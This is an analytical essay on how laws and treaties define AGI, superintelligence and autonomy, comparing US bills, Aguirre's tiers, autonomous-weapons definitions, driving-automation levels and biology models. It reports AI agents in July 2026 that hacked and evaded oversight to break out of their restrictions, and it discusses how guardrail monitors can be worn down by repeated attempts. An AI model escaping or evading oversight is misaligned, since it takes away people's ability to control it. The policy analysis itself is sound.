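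These incidents are a good reason to regulate particular abilities without waiting for a system that has all of them. None of the agents had to outperform people in most domains to break out of its restrictions. A regulator who applied only a joint definition of superintelligence might have concluded that it didn't cover the July agents and taken no action. The incidents give less support to the bill's broadest wording, which covers anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. They show that hacking and evading oversight are dangerous, but a ban on those two abilities wouldn't need that clause.

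The Los Angeles Times' *Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes statements supporting the bill from a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, but describes the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Casar has since proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which might also attract Republicans, in an interview released on 11 November and quoted by Reason. Asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill. That bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and doesn't define it, so a skinny bill would still need a definition.

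### Three systems under both bills

The table applies both bills to three invented systems. The amounts of training compute are invented too.

| System | Training operations | S. 2938: superintelligence? | S. 2938: duties? | S. 5493: banned? | S. 5493: paused? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current agent | 5 × 10²⁵ | Arguable | No | Probably, for accelerating AI research | Yes |
| Highly capable model without tools | 2 × 10²⁶ | Arguable, because a scaffold is easy to add | Yes | Yes, if it beats people in most domains | Yes |
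| Narrow biological model | 10²⁴ | No | No | Yes, if it helps to design weapons | No |

S. 2938 would impose duties on the developer of the model that only answers questions, but not on the developer of the agent that acts by itself. The definition of superintelligence doesn't change this, because the department would test only systems above the compute threshold. Even if the agent met all three characteristics, its developer would have no duties to the department.

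The biological model can't run a business or write a novel, so it lacks two of the three characteristics in S. 2938, however dangerous it is. The either-or bill covers it because it has one listed trait, the ability to help with weapons design, and that bill sets no minimum for compute. This trait is also easier to test for than most of the others in either bill. Evaluators can measure how much the model helps by comparing people who have it with people who have only textbooks and a search engine.

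They would still have to decide how much help is too much. A model that predicts which changes make a virus more infectious could help a vaccine developer prepare for those changes or help someone else produce them. According to Roll Call, Casar hopes AI will bring medical breakthroughs and says the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems. But the precursor list, if read strictly, could ban some models that researchers would use to make those breakthroughs.

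### Frontier models below 10²⁶ operations

Compute thresholds avoid these arguments about wording, but only if the most capable models exceed them. As algorithms improve, developers can reach the same performance with fewer operations, so one of the world's best models could stay below 10²⁶.

S. 2938 would miss such a model, because the department would test only systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and developers would have to take part in the programme before deploying a system only if it was above that limit. The model's developer might still have to join the programme because of another model above the limit. The department could spend months testing a model that took a lot of compute to train, while a better and more efficient one was released without its tests.

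An official who relied on outside estimates of training compute might not notice the gap. Only the developer's own records could settle the matter, and S. 2938 lets the Secretary request records only from developers already above the threshold. The bill has no procedure for checking a developer's claim to be below it.

The Sanders and Casar bill would do better for now because its threshold is ten times lower, but that may not last. If language models improved at the rate Aguirre cites for image recognition, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in about two and a half years.

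Lowering the threshold further to include strong small models would also bring in many large, older models that are worse at difficult reasoning, because training compute depends heavily on size. By the usual approximation, Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B reaches 10²⁵ operations after about 4 trillion tokens of training data. The 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that beat it on the EU's direct test of generality would need about 119 trillion tokens to reach the same total.

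Missing a system is a bigger problem for a liability exemption than for S. 2938. If a highly autonomous, general and intelligent model stayed within the compute limits of Aguirre's safe harbour, anyone it injured would have to prove that the developer was at fault. Officials who noticed a gap in S. 2938 could at least ask Congress to close it for future models, but by the time anyone noticed a gap in the exemption, it could already have determined who pays for the harm.

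A law could also place duties on companies according to their total computing power instead of the compute used to train a single model. A company with hundreds of thousands of advanced chips can't hide its size by training more efficiently. Regulators would then know which companies to inspect, but they would still need a way to decide which of those companies' models were dangerous.

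## Earlier definitions that required high autonomy: weapons and cars

Governments had to define machine autonomy well before anyone drafted a bill on superintelligence, because weapons and cars were starting to act by themselves. In both fields, officials adopted or proposed definitions so demanding that they excluded most of the machines people were building.

### China's five characteristics

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty that bans or restricts weapons considered indiscriminate or excessively injurious. Its members, now 128 states, have discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2014. In April 2018 China's delegation called for a new protocol to ban the use of "fully autonomous lethal weapons systems". Kania (2018), in *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes the position paper that China had released a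 few days earlier, which gave these weapons five characteristics:

- **Lethality.**
- **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or has control at any point while the weapon carries out its task.
- **Impossibility of termination:** once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it.
- **Indiscriminate effect:** it kills and maims whatever the conditions, scenarios and targets.
- **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

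Kania points out that a weapon falls outside this definition if a person has even a limited part in its operation, if it can tell legitimate targets from others, or if it has a shut-off for malfunctions. The basic anti-personnel mine, one of the simplest existing weapons, probably comes closest to meeting the definition. It kills, needs no operator, can't be called off and can't distinguish a soldier from a child, but it doesn't qualify because it doesn't learn.

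The fifth characteristic is also nearly impossible to establish in advance. A weapon can exceed testers' expectations only by learning something they can't predict, so they have little evidence that it will.

A ban on such weapons would have required China to give up very little. Kania thinks the Chinese military is unlikely to want a weapon it can't control, since its command culture favours centralised control. The proposed ban also covered only the weapons' use. On the day China announced it, the country's air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous swarms of drones. The military's 2011 dictionary has a broader definition, describing an "artificial intelligence weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. A weapon that reliably distinguished its targets would meet this definition but fail the diplomats' for that reason.

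China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) kept the five characteristics but used them to define "unacceptable" weapons, which states should ban. "Acceptable" weapons could be highly autonomous as long as they stayed under human control, complied with the laws of war and people could suspend them at any time. Each country would decide how to regulate these weapons.

Some weapons fit neither category. One example would be a drone that hunts only tanks and doesn't learn, but that its operator can't recall once the enemy jams the radio link. It lacks two of the five characteristics, so it isn't clearly unacceptable, but there are times when nobody can suspend it, so it isn't acceptable either. The paper encourages "more specific evaluation criteria" for autonomy and evolution, so China recognised that these two of its five conditions needed a better test.

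According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, China still required all five characteristics in its contributions to the 2025 talks. The institute notes that this definition excludes many systems China is developing, some of which might not reliably distinguish civilians from combatants.

### Britain's "higher-level intent"

The UK Ministry of Defence reached a similar result by requiring intelligence. It defined an autonomous weapon as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". According to Army Technology, the ministry contrasted this with an automated system, which follows programmed rules. A drone that searched a valley for tanks and attacked any it found could therefore count as automated. To be autonomous, it would have to take an order such as "keep the enemy from crossing the river" and work out how to carry it out.

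In April 2018 the House of Lords committee on AI called this definition "clearly out of step" with those of other countries and asked the government to change it within eight months. Holyrood's *UK Government is at risk of "stumbling into dangerous territory"* reports that the committee also warned that Britain could end up "stumbling through a semantic haze into dangerous territory". *Lords AI committee*, by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, says the definition belongs in science fiction.

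According to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Ministry of Defence*, the government replied that there was no internationally accepted definition to adopt. This was true but partly circular, since a major military power with an unusual definition made agreement harder. The ministry did soften its approach in a 2018 concept note, which Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) described as a welcome sign of flexibility.

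By 2022 the ministry was using a five-step scale, from systems that a human operates to systems that make independent decisions within goals humans have set. UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* adds that the ministry requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any AI weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. This rule applies however well the weapon understands its orders.

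Britain still had no operational definition of an autonomous weapon in April 2024. Parallel Parliament's *Friday 19th April 2024* (2024) records a peer telling the Lords that the ministry had argued an "overly narrow definition could become quickly outdated". The ministry's own earlier wording supports that argument, because machines were far from understanding an officer's intent in 2018, but a drone controlled by one of today's language models could arguably do it. The peers understood that the government was using NATO's definition of "autonomous" in the meantime, though Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024) records the complaint that this left words such as "desired" and "goals" unclear.

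### How the UN text treats the same conditions

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft by the UN's expert group on these weapons, instead defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a system that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The definition covers such a system even if a person set the target's parameters beforehand.

All five of China's characteristics have some counterpart in the draft, but most of them are no longer conditions for being an autonomous weapon.

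| China's condition | Treatment in the UN draft of December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Lethality | A weapon is covered even if people can use it without killing anyone |
| Autonomy | Part of the definition, but only for identifying, selecting and engaging a target |
| Impossibility of termination | States should ensure that the weapon can be deactivated in time, or that it disables or destroys itself |
| Indiscriminate effect | States may not use weapons that are inherently indiscriminate |
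| Evolution | States should ensure that the weapon can't significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention |

Adding an off switch therefore takes a weapon outside the ban under China's definition but not under the UN draft, where the switch is one of the safeguards a state should provide.

The group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) quotes a definition that keeps the same three tasks. In the UN transcript of the last day, the chair explains that the definition depends on what a system can do. The group had rejected proposals to base it on a system's design purpose or primary function. The definition would therefore presumably cover a naval gun that normally waits for an officer's approval but can fire by itself in another mode.

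The chair distinguished a specific group of targets that military personnel have picked out, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets within which the system chooses. A weapon told to find and attack tanks clearly falls under the definition. Lawyers could still disagree about one told to attack "the tanks in that wood", because it isn't obvious whether the officer or the weapon has chosen them.

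In August the Red Cross had called the draft definition "workable", described it as the foundation for every later provision, and urged states not to narrow it (ICRC, 2026). A campaigner quoted in The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* complained that states had heavily diluted the text in the last hours. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists some of the deletions, including references to the weapons' design, development, predictability and reliability. China and Britain still welcomed the report, according to another UN transcript.

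### Who classifies a weapon

A state normally classifies its own weapons. Under the UN draft, each government would conduct a legal review before deploying a system, with no outside inspector, and could choose whether to share information about the review. The choice between classifying weapons by capability and by design purpose is therefore especially important, because a government can always describe a weapon's purpose as defensive, whereas another country may be able to observe what the weapon does in battle.

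Armies have begun to use weapons with at least some autonomy. The Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding the Global Debate on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) cites reports from Ukraine, Libya, and Israel and Palestine about systems including the Saker Scout, the Kargu-II and Gospel. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (The Straits Times, March 2026) described growing concern about semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza.

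No treaty on autonomous weapons was in force, so the Chinese and British definitions are not to blame for this. But a treaty based on China's five characteristics would have left armies free to use almost all of these systems. The UN definition would also exclude some of them, such as Gospel, which recommends targets and leaves the attack to people.

### The levels of driving automation

Cars are a better test because California did put a definition of autonomy into force. The definition relies on a scale published by SAE International, an engineering society.

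| SAE level | What the system does | What the person does | Autonomous in California? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or intervenes briefly, as in emergency braking | Drives | No |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving | No |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches constantly and takes over whenever necessary | No |
| 3 | Drives in certain conditions | Takes over when the system asks | Yes |
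| 4 | Drives in certain conditions and reaches a safe stop by itself if it has to | Nothing while the system is driving | Yes |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing | Yes |

The step from Level 2 to Level 3 changes what the driver has to do more than what the car does. Two cars could drive the same route in the same way and still be at different levels, because the Level 2 driver has to watch the road throughout, while the Level 3 driver may read until the car signals them to take over. The user-based levels for AI agents divide responsibility in much the same way. Under SAE's standard, a feature's level depends on what the manufacturer designed it to do, so the manufacturer is normally the first to classify it.

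In California, a company needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test or deploy a vehicle on public roads if the vehicle counts as autonomous. The DMV has also published yearly figures on how often human drivers had to take over from autonomous vehicles during testing.

### Tesla's letters to the regulator

By early 2021 Tesla was charging customers $10,000 extra for a package called "Full Self-Driving", and its chief executive, Elon Musk, was telling investors that the technology would turn Teslas into robotaxis. Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) contrasts this with letters from the company's lawyers to the DMV, which the legal transparency website PlainSite had released.

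Tesla had given selected customers a test version of software that could steer on city streets. The DMV asked for an immediate explanation, to make sure the company wasn't testing an autonomous vehicle without a permit. In a letter quoted in Zeus News' *Tesla Admits Current ‘Full Self-Driving Beta’ Will Always Be a Level 2*, Tesla lawyer Eric Williams answered that the feature continued to "firmly root the vehicle in SAE Level 2 capability" and didn't make it autonomous under the state's definition. MotorBiscuit reports that Tesla had assured the DMV, in an earlier exchange about one of Musk's tweets, that it wouldn't deploy any autonomous feature without a permit.

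Tesla needed no permit to let customers try the software because it counted as driver assistance. Customers drove with it on public roads and posted recordings online. Tesla reported few autonomous miles to the DMV. According to Electrek, the company claimed to be testing its autonomous system on private roads in California and in states with weaker disclosure requirements.

The Level 2 label was convenient for the company, but the DMV checked it. When State Senator Lena Gonzalez asked whether the trials endangered the public, the department's director, Steve Gordon, replied that officials had seen several demonstrations, consulted experts at the University of California, Berkeley, and concluded that the software was at Level 2. TechYes' *Tesla fsd beta california dmv autonomous vehicle letter* quotes Gordon as explaining that, in a demonstration in November 2020, the car had been unable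 to complete the whole task of driving safely on its own.

That is a reasonable basis for calling a finished product driver assistance, but a much weaker one for exempting a prototype from testing permits, which are required because unfinished systems can't yet drive safely on their own. Tesla's software was too limited in 2020 to be autonomous, but it was an early version of an autonomous system if judged by the robotaxis that Musk was promising. The outcome in California therefore depended on whether officials looked at what the software could already do or at what Tesla was trying to build, which Tesla described differently to the regulator and to its investors.

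Gordon promised to make sure that Tesla operated under the right permits if the feature came to meet the definition. But a company can change its software at any time, so a demonstration can soon be out of date unless the regulator repeats it.

### The regulator turns to advertising

The DMV had more success challenging how Tesla described its cars. California prohibits companies from advertising a vehicle as autonomous if it doesn't meet the regulatory definition, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Is Under Review By California's DMV For Claims About FSD*. Tesla couldn't easily argue that its cars were self-driving, because it had insisted in letters to the department that they weren't. InsideEVs reports that Tesla instead argued that the DMV had implicitly accepted the brand names by taking no action against them for years.

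In December 2025 the California DMV adopted a judge's conclusion that the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and broke state law. Its announcement, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, still describes the features as driver assistance. The department reduced the proposed penalties, permanently stayed the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing licence and gave the company 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot". Tesla changed its marketing and avoided suspension, according to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*.

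The DMV therefore corrected the name without changing the classification. Drivers are less likely to overestimate the software, which matters for safety, but Tesla didn't have to get an autonomous-vehicle permit for it. A similar rule for AI could stop a company from selling a model to customers as AGI while telling a regulator that it isn't, but the company could comply just by no longer calling the model AGI.

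### Where the comparison with AGI fails

China's definition includes properties that hardly any army wants, because a weapon that can't be stopped and attacks indiscriminately is dangerous to its owner. A state can leave out those properties and lose nothing. But customers pay for autonomy, generality and intelligence, so a developer who removes one of them to escape Aguirre's strictest rules makes the product less valuable. Several companies are openly trying to build systems with all three. Aguirre's definition is therefore much less likely than China's to describe something nobody makes.

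Driving is also a single task that an official can watch from the passenger seat, and the DMV could see within a few trips that Tesla's software needed help. No comparable test would show whether an AI agent can do most kinds of expert work. However, a Level 2 car has a licensed driver who is supposed to watch the road all the time, while an AI agent that is not covered by the strictest rules may have nobody watching it.

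Tesla could release its software without prior approval because it considered the software Level 2, and the DMV investigated afterwards. Under Aguirre's scheme, a developer who wanted an exemption for a weak, narrow or passive system would first need an agency or accredited auditor to approve its safety case. This would make it harder for developers to classify their own systems, though the auditor would still have to choose between judging a system by the developer's intentions and judging it by its abilities. Aguirre's wording on autonomy counts what somebody can easily make a system do, so it is closer to the UN chair's emphasis on capability than to SAE's reliance on design.

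### The defence of a narrow definition

China's 2022 paper gives a serious argument for keeping the definition narrow. Much of the technology in autonomous weapons also has civilian uses, so if the talks cover more of it, countries will raise more objections and be less likely to agree on anything. They might agree to ban the worst weapons even if they wouldn't agree to ban a wider group.

The paper cites the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons as a precedent. The protocol prohibits lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness but lets armies use lasers for measuring distances and marking targets, even though these can blind people by accident. States could accept the ban because they kept the lasers they considered most useful. A narrow definition based on design intent can therefore produce a binding treaty. The precedent supports a narrow ban on AGI only if the systems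 the ban does not cover are, like laser rangefinders, much less dangerous than those it covers.

The talks on autonomous weapons give China's argument less support. Its narrow definition had been available since 2018 but had not led to a treaty, and the expert group eventually reached consensus on a broad definition. The broad definition was easier to agree on because a system could meet it without being banned. At the September meeting, Switzerland described this as a two-tier approach that prohibits some systems and regulates others (UN, 2026).

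It also helped that the text wasn't binding. Portugal's delegate told the same meeting that states could be more flexible because they weren't negotiating a treaty. Turkey accepted the definition as merely descriptive and said for the record that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. States might have fought much harder over the same words if the words had created legal duties.

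Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the treaty's members gave the expert group two more years to prepare an international instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a binding one. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The conference president said the group would work out which autonomous weapons international law can prohibit and which it can only regulate. China could again propose its five characteristics as the dividing line.

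## Dangerous systems that lack one of the three properties

A narrow definition of AGI makes sense only if the systems it leaves out are much less dangerous. Aguirre argues for requiring all three properties because a machine that lacks one still needs someone to supply it. But people often can supply the missing property. A virologist can provide the breadth that a biology model lacks, a free program can provide autonomy, and a thousand cheap agents working together might have the skill that none of them has alone.

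### A sole trigger or a top tier

How much this matters depends on how the law uses the definition. A legislature could impose duties on developers only when a system has all three properties. Or it could impose the strictest duties in that case and lighter ones when a system has only one or two.

Driving licences show the difference between testing only the most dangerous category and giving that category an extra test. If only lorry drivers needed a licence, anyone could drive a car without a test, and a narrow definition of "lorry" would let people drive some heavy vehicles untested too. If car drivers needed an ordinary licence and lorry drivers needed an extra one, the same definition would do far less damage, because drivers of those heavy vehicles would still need the ordinary licence.

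A single dangerous system that lacks one of the three properties is enough to show that the definition fails as the only trigger for duties. If the definition instead marks the top tier of several, a critic must also show that the duties in the lower tiers are too light for that system.

Aguirre's licensing scheme puts systems with all three properties in the top tier, but systems with one or two can still face safety cases and audits. The liability scheme applies strict liability only to systems with all three. People harmed by other systems can still sue, but they must prove fault.

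### Biology models that aren't general

A model that can only design viruses could still be dangerous. Evo 2, created by the Stanford engineer Brian Hie and colleagues, learned from DNA sequences much as a chatbot's model learns from text. Given a snippet of DNA, it writes more. In August 2026 the team published an experiment in which Evo 2 and an earlier version wrote complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. The team started from a well-studied virus with fewer than 6,000 letters of DNA and narrowed thousands of candidates to nearly 300 (Stanford University, *AI designs a novel E. coli killer*, 2026).

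Sixteen of the 285 genomes the team managed to build produced working viruses, according to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026). Some killed *E. coli* better than the natural virus. A mixture of the new viruses also overcame bacteria that had become resistant to the natural one, which could lead to new treatments for infections.

These viruses can't infect people. Pappas, in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?*, adds that they are more than 90% similar to known viruses and that the model's training data excluded viruses that infect plants or animals. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), no published study has yet shown AI designing a new human pathogen from start to finish, with laboratory tests to confirm that it works. The danger is therefore still a forecast, but the review also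 says that the barriers between a design and a physical organism are shrinking.

Under Aguirre's criteria, Evo 2 is neither autonomous nor general, so it belongs in RT-1 at most. Its developers would have no duties before training and would need a safety case before release only if a regulator considered the risk high enough. Hie has already released the model for anyone to download, and argues that natural pathogens are a greater risk because they are easier to obtain and produce. Hie adds that developers can build safety checks into an AI tool, whereas evolution has none. The first argument is stronger. Leaving dangerous viruses out of the training data is a safety check, but someone with the model and the missing data can train it further, and other researchers have already adapted Evo 2 to new tasks.

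Under the EU's AI Act, a model can avoid safety requirements because it lacks generality. EvolutionaryScale's ESM3 designs proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, shape or function, and the model fills in the rest. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, conclude that the Act doesn't meaningfully regulate it. The Act requires developers to assess and reduce the risk that a model will help people make biological weapons, but only if the model counts as general-purpose. ESM3 can do many things with proteins but nothing with human language, so it probably doesn't count as general-purpose under the European Commission's guidelines.

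The Act lists biological sequences among the kinds of input and output that the Commission should consider when it decides whether a model poses a systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model that is below the compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but these duties apply only to general-purpose models, and ESM3 isn't one under the Commission's guidelines. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could still decide that a wide range of protein tasks is general enough.

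It is less clear how much danger the gap creates. Qureshi and colleagues judge that ESM3 could plausibly make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, but they call this judgement subjective and cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk. Their compute figure also looks wrong. They report 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the smallest version, which anyone can download, but its 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion training tokens imply only about 6.5 × 10²¹ by the usual approximation. The reported figure better fits the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. If they did report the wrong version's figure, the version that is easiest to misuse also falls below the 10²³ FLOP threshold in the Commission's test for general-purpose models.

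Training compute is a poor fallback for identifying such models anyway. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, which is at least 100,000 times less than the liability safe harbour could allow. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* says that whether compute predicts the risk of biological tools at all is an open question, and that many research groups in different countries build them. Generality doesn't predict the usefulness of these tools very well. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) finds that purpose-built tools still outperform large biological models on specific tasks.

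### The virology exception

In a footnote to the licensing scheme, Aguirre suggests a higher tier for AI with expert ability in virology, even if it is narrow and passive, and mentions that the 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, did something similar. That order required developers to report most models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but set the threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

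The exception is sensible and answers most of the objection to the tiers. A virology model in RT-2 would need a safety case whether or not a regulator asked for one. But it would be there because of what it knows about viruses, regardless of how many of the three properties it has. The top tier would then require all three properties together, while a model could enter a lower tier through either its properties or its dangerous knowledge. Somebody would have to maintain a list of dangerous subjects, which would obviously include virology and probably chemistry and hacking, and each subject would need its own test.

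The footnote doesn't extend to liability. A narrow, passive virology model trained with little compute could qualify for three of Aguirre's safe harbours. If someone used it to cause an outbreak, the victims would have to prove that the developer was at fault, even though a criminal chose to use it that way. Aguirre regards such a system as dangerous enough for a higher tier but leaves its developer under the ordinary liability rule, so the objection to a sole trigger succeeds here.

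A defender can reply that other laws cover narrow dangers. Aguirre points out that US law already imposes strict liability on people who transport infectious agents. Laws can also target the step where a design is turned into a physical object. Most laboratories order DNA from specialist suppliers, and a supplier can check each order for dangerous sequences without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote it, or how general the AI was.

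That reply depends on laws that are only partly in place. The White House issued a new screening policy on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes it as a clear improvement with a large gap. From October 2027, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which will have to screen every order of 50 or more letters and verify their customers. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must block any job that an approved screening program hasn't authorised. The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, and a later president could revise it. Bills to cover everyone are pending in both chambers of Congress.

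According to Pappas, Microsoft found in 2025 that AI-generated sequences for toxic proteins could get past suppliers' screening, and software patches only reduced the problem. Some researchers therefore also want to restrict access to training data about what makes viruses more dangerous. This rule would not need a definition of AGI either, but nobody yet knows how much a model could work out from the data that remained public.

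### The old dispute over tools and agents

A model that only answers questions lacks autonomy, but people have argued for years about whether such models would stay that way. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* that researchers worried about AI had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps, for example, is a tool. It calculates the best route and shows it to the driver, who can ignore it. Karnofsky thought a far more powerful AI could work the same way, calculating which action would best serve a goal and showing the answer to a person instead of acting on it.

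Gwern Branwen's 2016 reply, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that companies that build only tools would fall behind in both speed and intelligence. The economic argument is that people are slow, so a trading firm whose software waits for approval will lose money to one whose software doesn't. The technical argument is that acting helps a system learn and think. An agent can choose which data to study, which experiment to run and how long to work on a hard problem, while a pure tool is limited to what it is given.

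In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler offered a third possibility. He expected AI to develop as a large collection of services, each with a bounded task such as translating a document or designing a chip. Together, the services could do everything people expect of AGI, including creating new services, without any single agent having broad, long-term goals.

Branwen was right about the market, since the leading companies now sell agents and OpenAI's own researchers typically run several at once. Drexler's picture fits biology fairly well, because specialised tools are still ahead there, but elsewhere one broadly trained model now does work that Drexler expected many services to do. Karnofsky's distinction still describes products well but describes models poorly, because a scaffold can turn a tool into an agent without changing the weights.

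Some harm doesn't require a scaffold, because a person can do the same job more slowly by carrying out each step a chatbot suggests. Aguirre gives the example of a criminal who wants chemical weapons. Today that person needs enough money to hire a team of chemists and has to persuade them to do something plainly illegal. With a capable AI tool, the criminal could get the same skill without having to persuade anyone.

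The licensing scheme deals with both cases reasonably well. A general, expert-level model that answers questions is in RT-2, and its developer has to keep the risk of major harm below a set level whether a program or a person acts on the answers. If somebody can easily make the model act by itself, it counts as autonomous and moves up to RT-3. The liability rules are weaker. A model that is hard to turn into an agent would be exempt from strict liability as "passive", even if a criminal followed its instructions by hand.

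### Scientist AI

Most capable models are now easy to turn into agents, so a "passive" system needs a design that makes this hard. The best-known proposal is the "Scientist AI" described by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which would explain the world without acting in it. One part generates theories that could account for the available data. Another uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. The aim is a system that can explain why a person might write a false sentence without learning to write false sentences itself.

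The Scientist AI has also been proposed as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate how likely the action was to cause harm, and software would block the action if the risk was too high. This could help a great deal, but an agent that keeps trying is more likely to get a harmful action through. If the guardrail caught 99% of harmful actions, independently each time, an agent that attempted 100 would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

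Critics dispute whether the predictor would stay passive. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* objects that a sufficiently powerful system for generating theories would probably form theories about itself. Errors in its picture of the world could then act like persistent goals that nobody had built in. The essay *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* expects the design to have the same alignment failures as agents, and doubts that the proposed training method would work.

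Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that predictors with hidden aims make up an exponentially small share of all possible predictors, so training is unlikely to produce one by accident. This holds only if training doesn't favour such predictors. Developers select models for accuracy, so if a predictor with hidden aims happened to be slightly more accurate, its rarity would offer little protection. The argument also doesn't cover people who add agency on purpose.

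Bengio has since made that second point more pressing. In an interview with Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in April 2026, he presented new research suggesting that developers could turn the same honest predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the approach is technically solid, or that it will be ready before ordinary agents become far more powerful.

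If Bengio is right, Scientist AI would no longer fit Aguirre's "passive" safe harbour, which excludes systems that become agents after modest modification. It would have to qualify under the safe harbour for systems with a safety guarantee. That might be the better basis for an exemption, because a regulator cares whether the system will hurt anyone, and lack of autonomy is only indirect evidence that it won't.

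### Many cheaper agents

A company could also build a powerful system from mediocre agents without improving any of them. In Aguirre's example of a 20-step job, an agent that is 90% reliable at each step finishes only 12% of the time. If three such agents do every step, a scaffold takes the majority answer, and their errors are independent, each step becomes about 97% reliable and the group finishes the job 57% of the time. With five agents per step, it finishes 84% of the time. The real gain would be smaller because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and voting works only where the scaffold can compare answers.

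Aguirre would exempt a "weak" system that is general and autonomous from strict liability, and gives the example of a limited but trustworthy personal assistant. The exemption makes sense for one assistant. It makes less sense for a thousand of them that share out a project and check each other's work. The verdict then depends on which unit an evaluator classifies, as in this invented case:

| Unit | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier |
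|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Strong, because a scaffold is easy to add | Strong | Below expert | RT-2 |
| One agent | Strong | Strong | Below expert | RT-2 |
| The whole group | Strong | Strong | Expert, if the checking works | RT-3 |

The model is the easiest unit to classify because it exists before release, doesn't change unless someone retrains it, and is clearly the responsibility of one company. The group of AIs is closest to the cause of the harm, but it may exist for only an afternoon. Reed and colleagues warn that an agent might recruit untrustworthy AIs, and that nobody in the chain of developers, deployers and users sees how the whole system works. It is hard to say who would write a safety case for a group that an agent assembled on its own.

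People treat groups as single agents in other settings. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention the philosophical literature on group agency, which covers groups from ant colonies to corporate boards. The law holds a company responsible for what its staff do together, even if no employee did anything very serious alone. But a group of AI agents doesn't have a register entry or named directors, as a company does. The nearest substitute is probably the person or company that started the group and pays for its computing.

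Aguirre's wording helps less here than it does with scaffolds, because the phrase "can easily be made to" appears only in the criterion for autonomy. A model therefore doesn't count as having expert intelligence just because someone could easily run many copies of it as an expert team. The modification clause in S. 2938 covers every characteristic in its definition, but a court might not consider running more copies of a model to be a modification.

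The compute rules give regulators a fairly mechanical way to decide where a group of agents ends. Aguirre also counts the computing done by other networks that feed into an output, so agents that exchange messages count as one system, and agents that work separately don't. An agent that runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second is far below the highest possible safe-harbour limit of 10¹⁹. A thousand of them feeding into one result would reach that limit, and ten thousand would reach the cap of 10²⁰, where the prohibition begins. But the count stops wherever a person has significantly changed the input, so a company could split the count by having an employee significantly edit what passes between two halves of the group.

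Aguirre also recommends deliberately building some groups, drawing on Drexler's idea of services. No component of these composite systems comes close to AGI, but the whole is highly general and capable, and people can follow and control what it does. Aguirre therefore accepts that a group can have properties its members lack. Applied consistently, the tiers would put a supervised composite in RT-2 and move it to RT-3 if its owner removed the supervision. Evaluators could prepare for this by testing a new model in teams as well as alone. They would have to choose a team size, though, and results from a team of ten may be of little use in predicting how a team of ten thousand would behave.

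### The July 2026 escape

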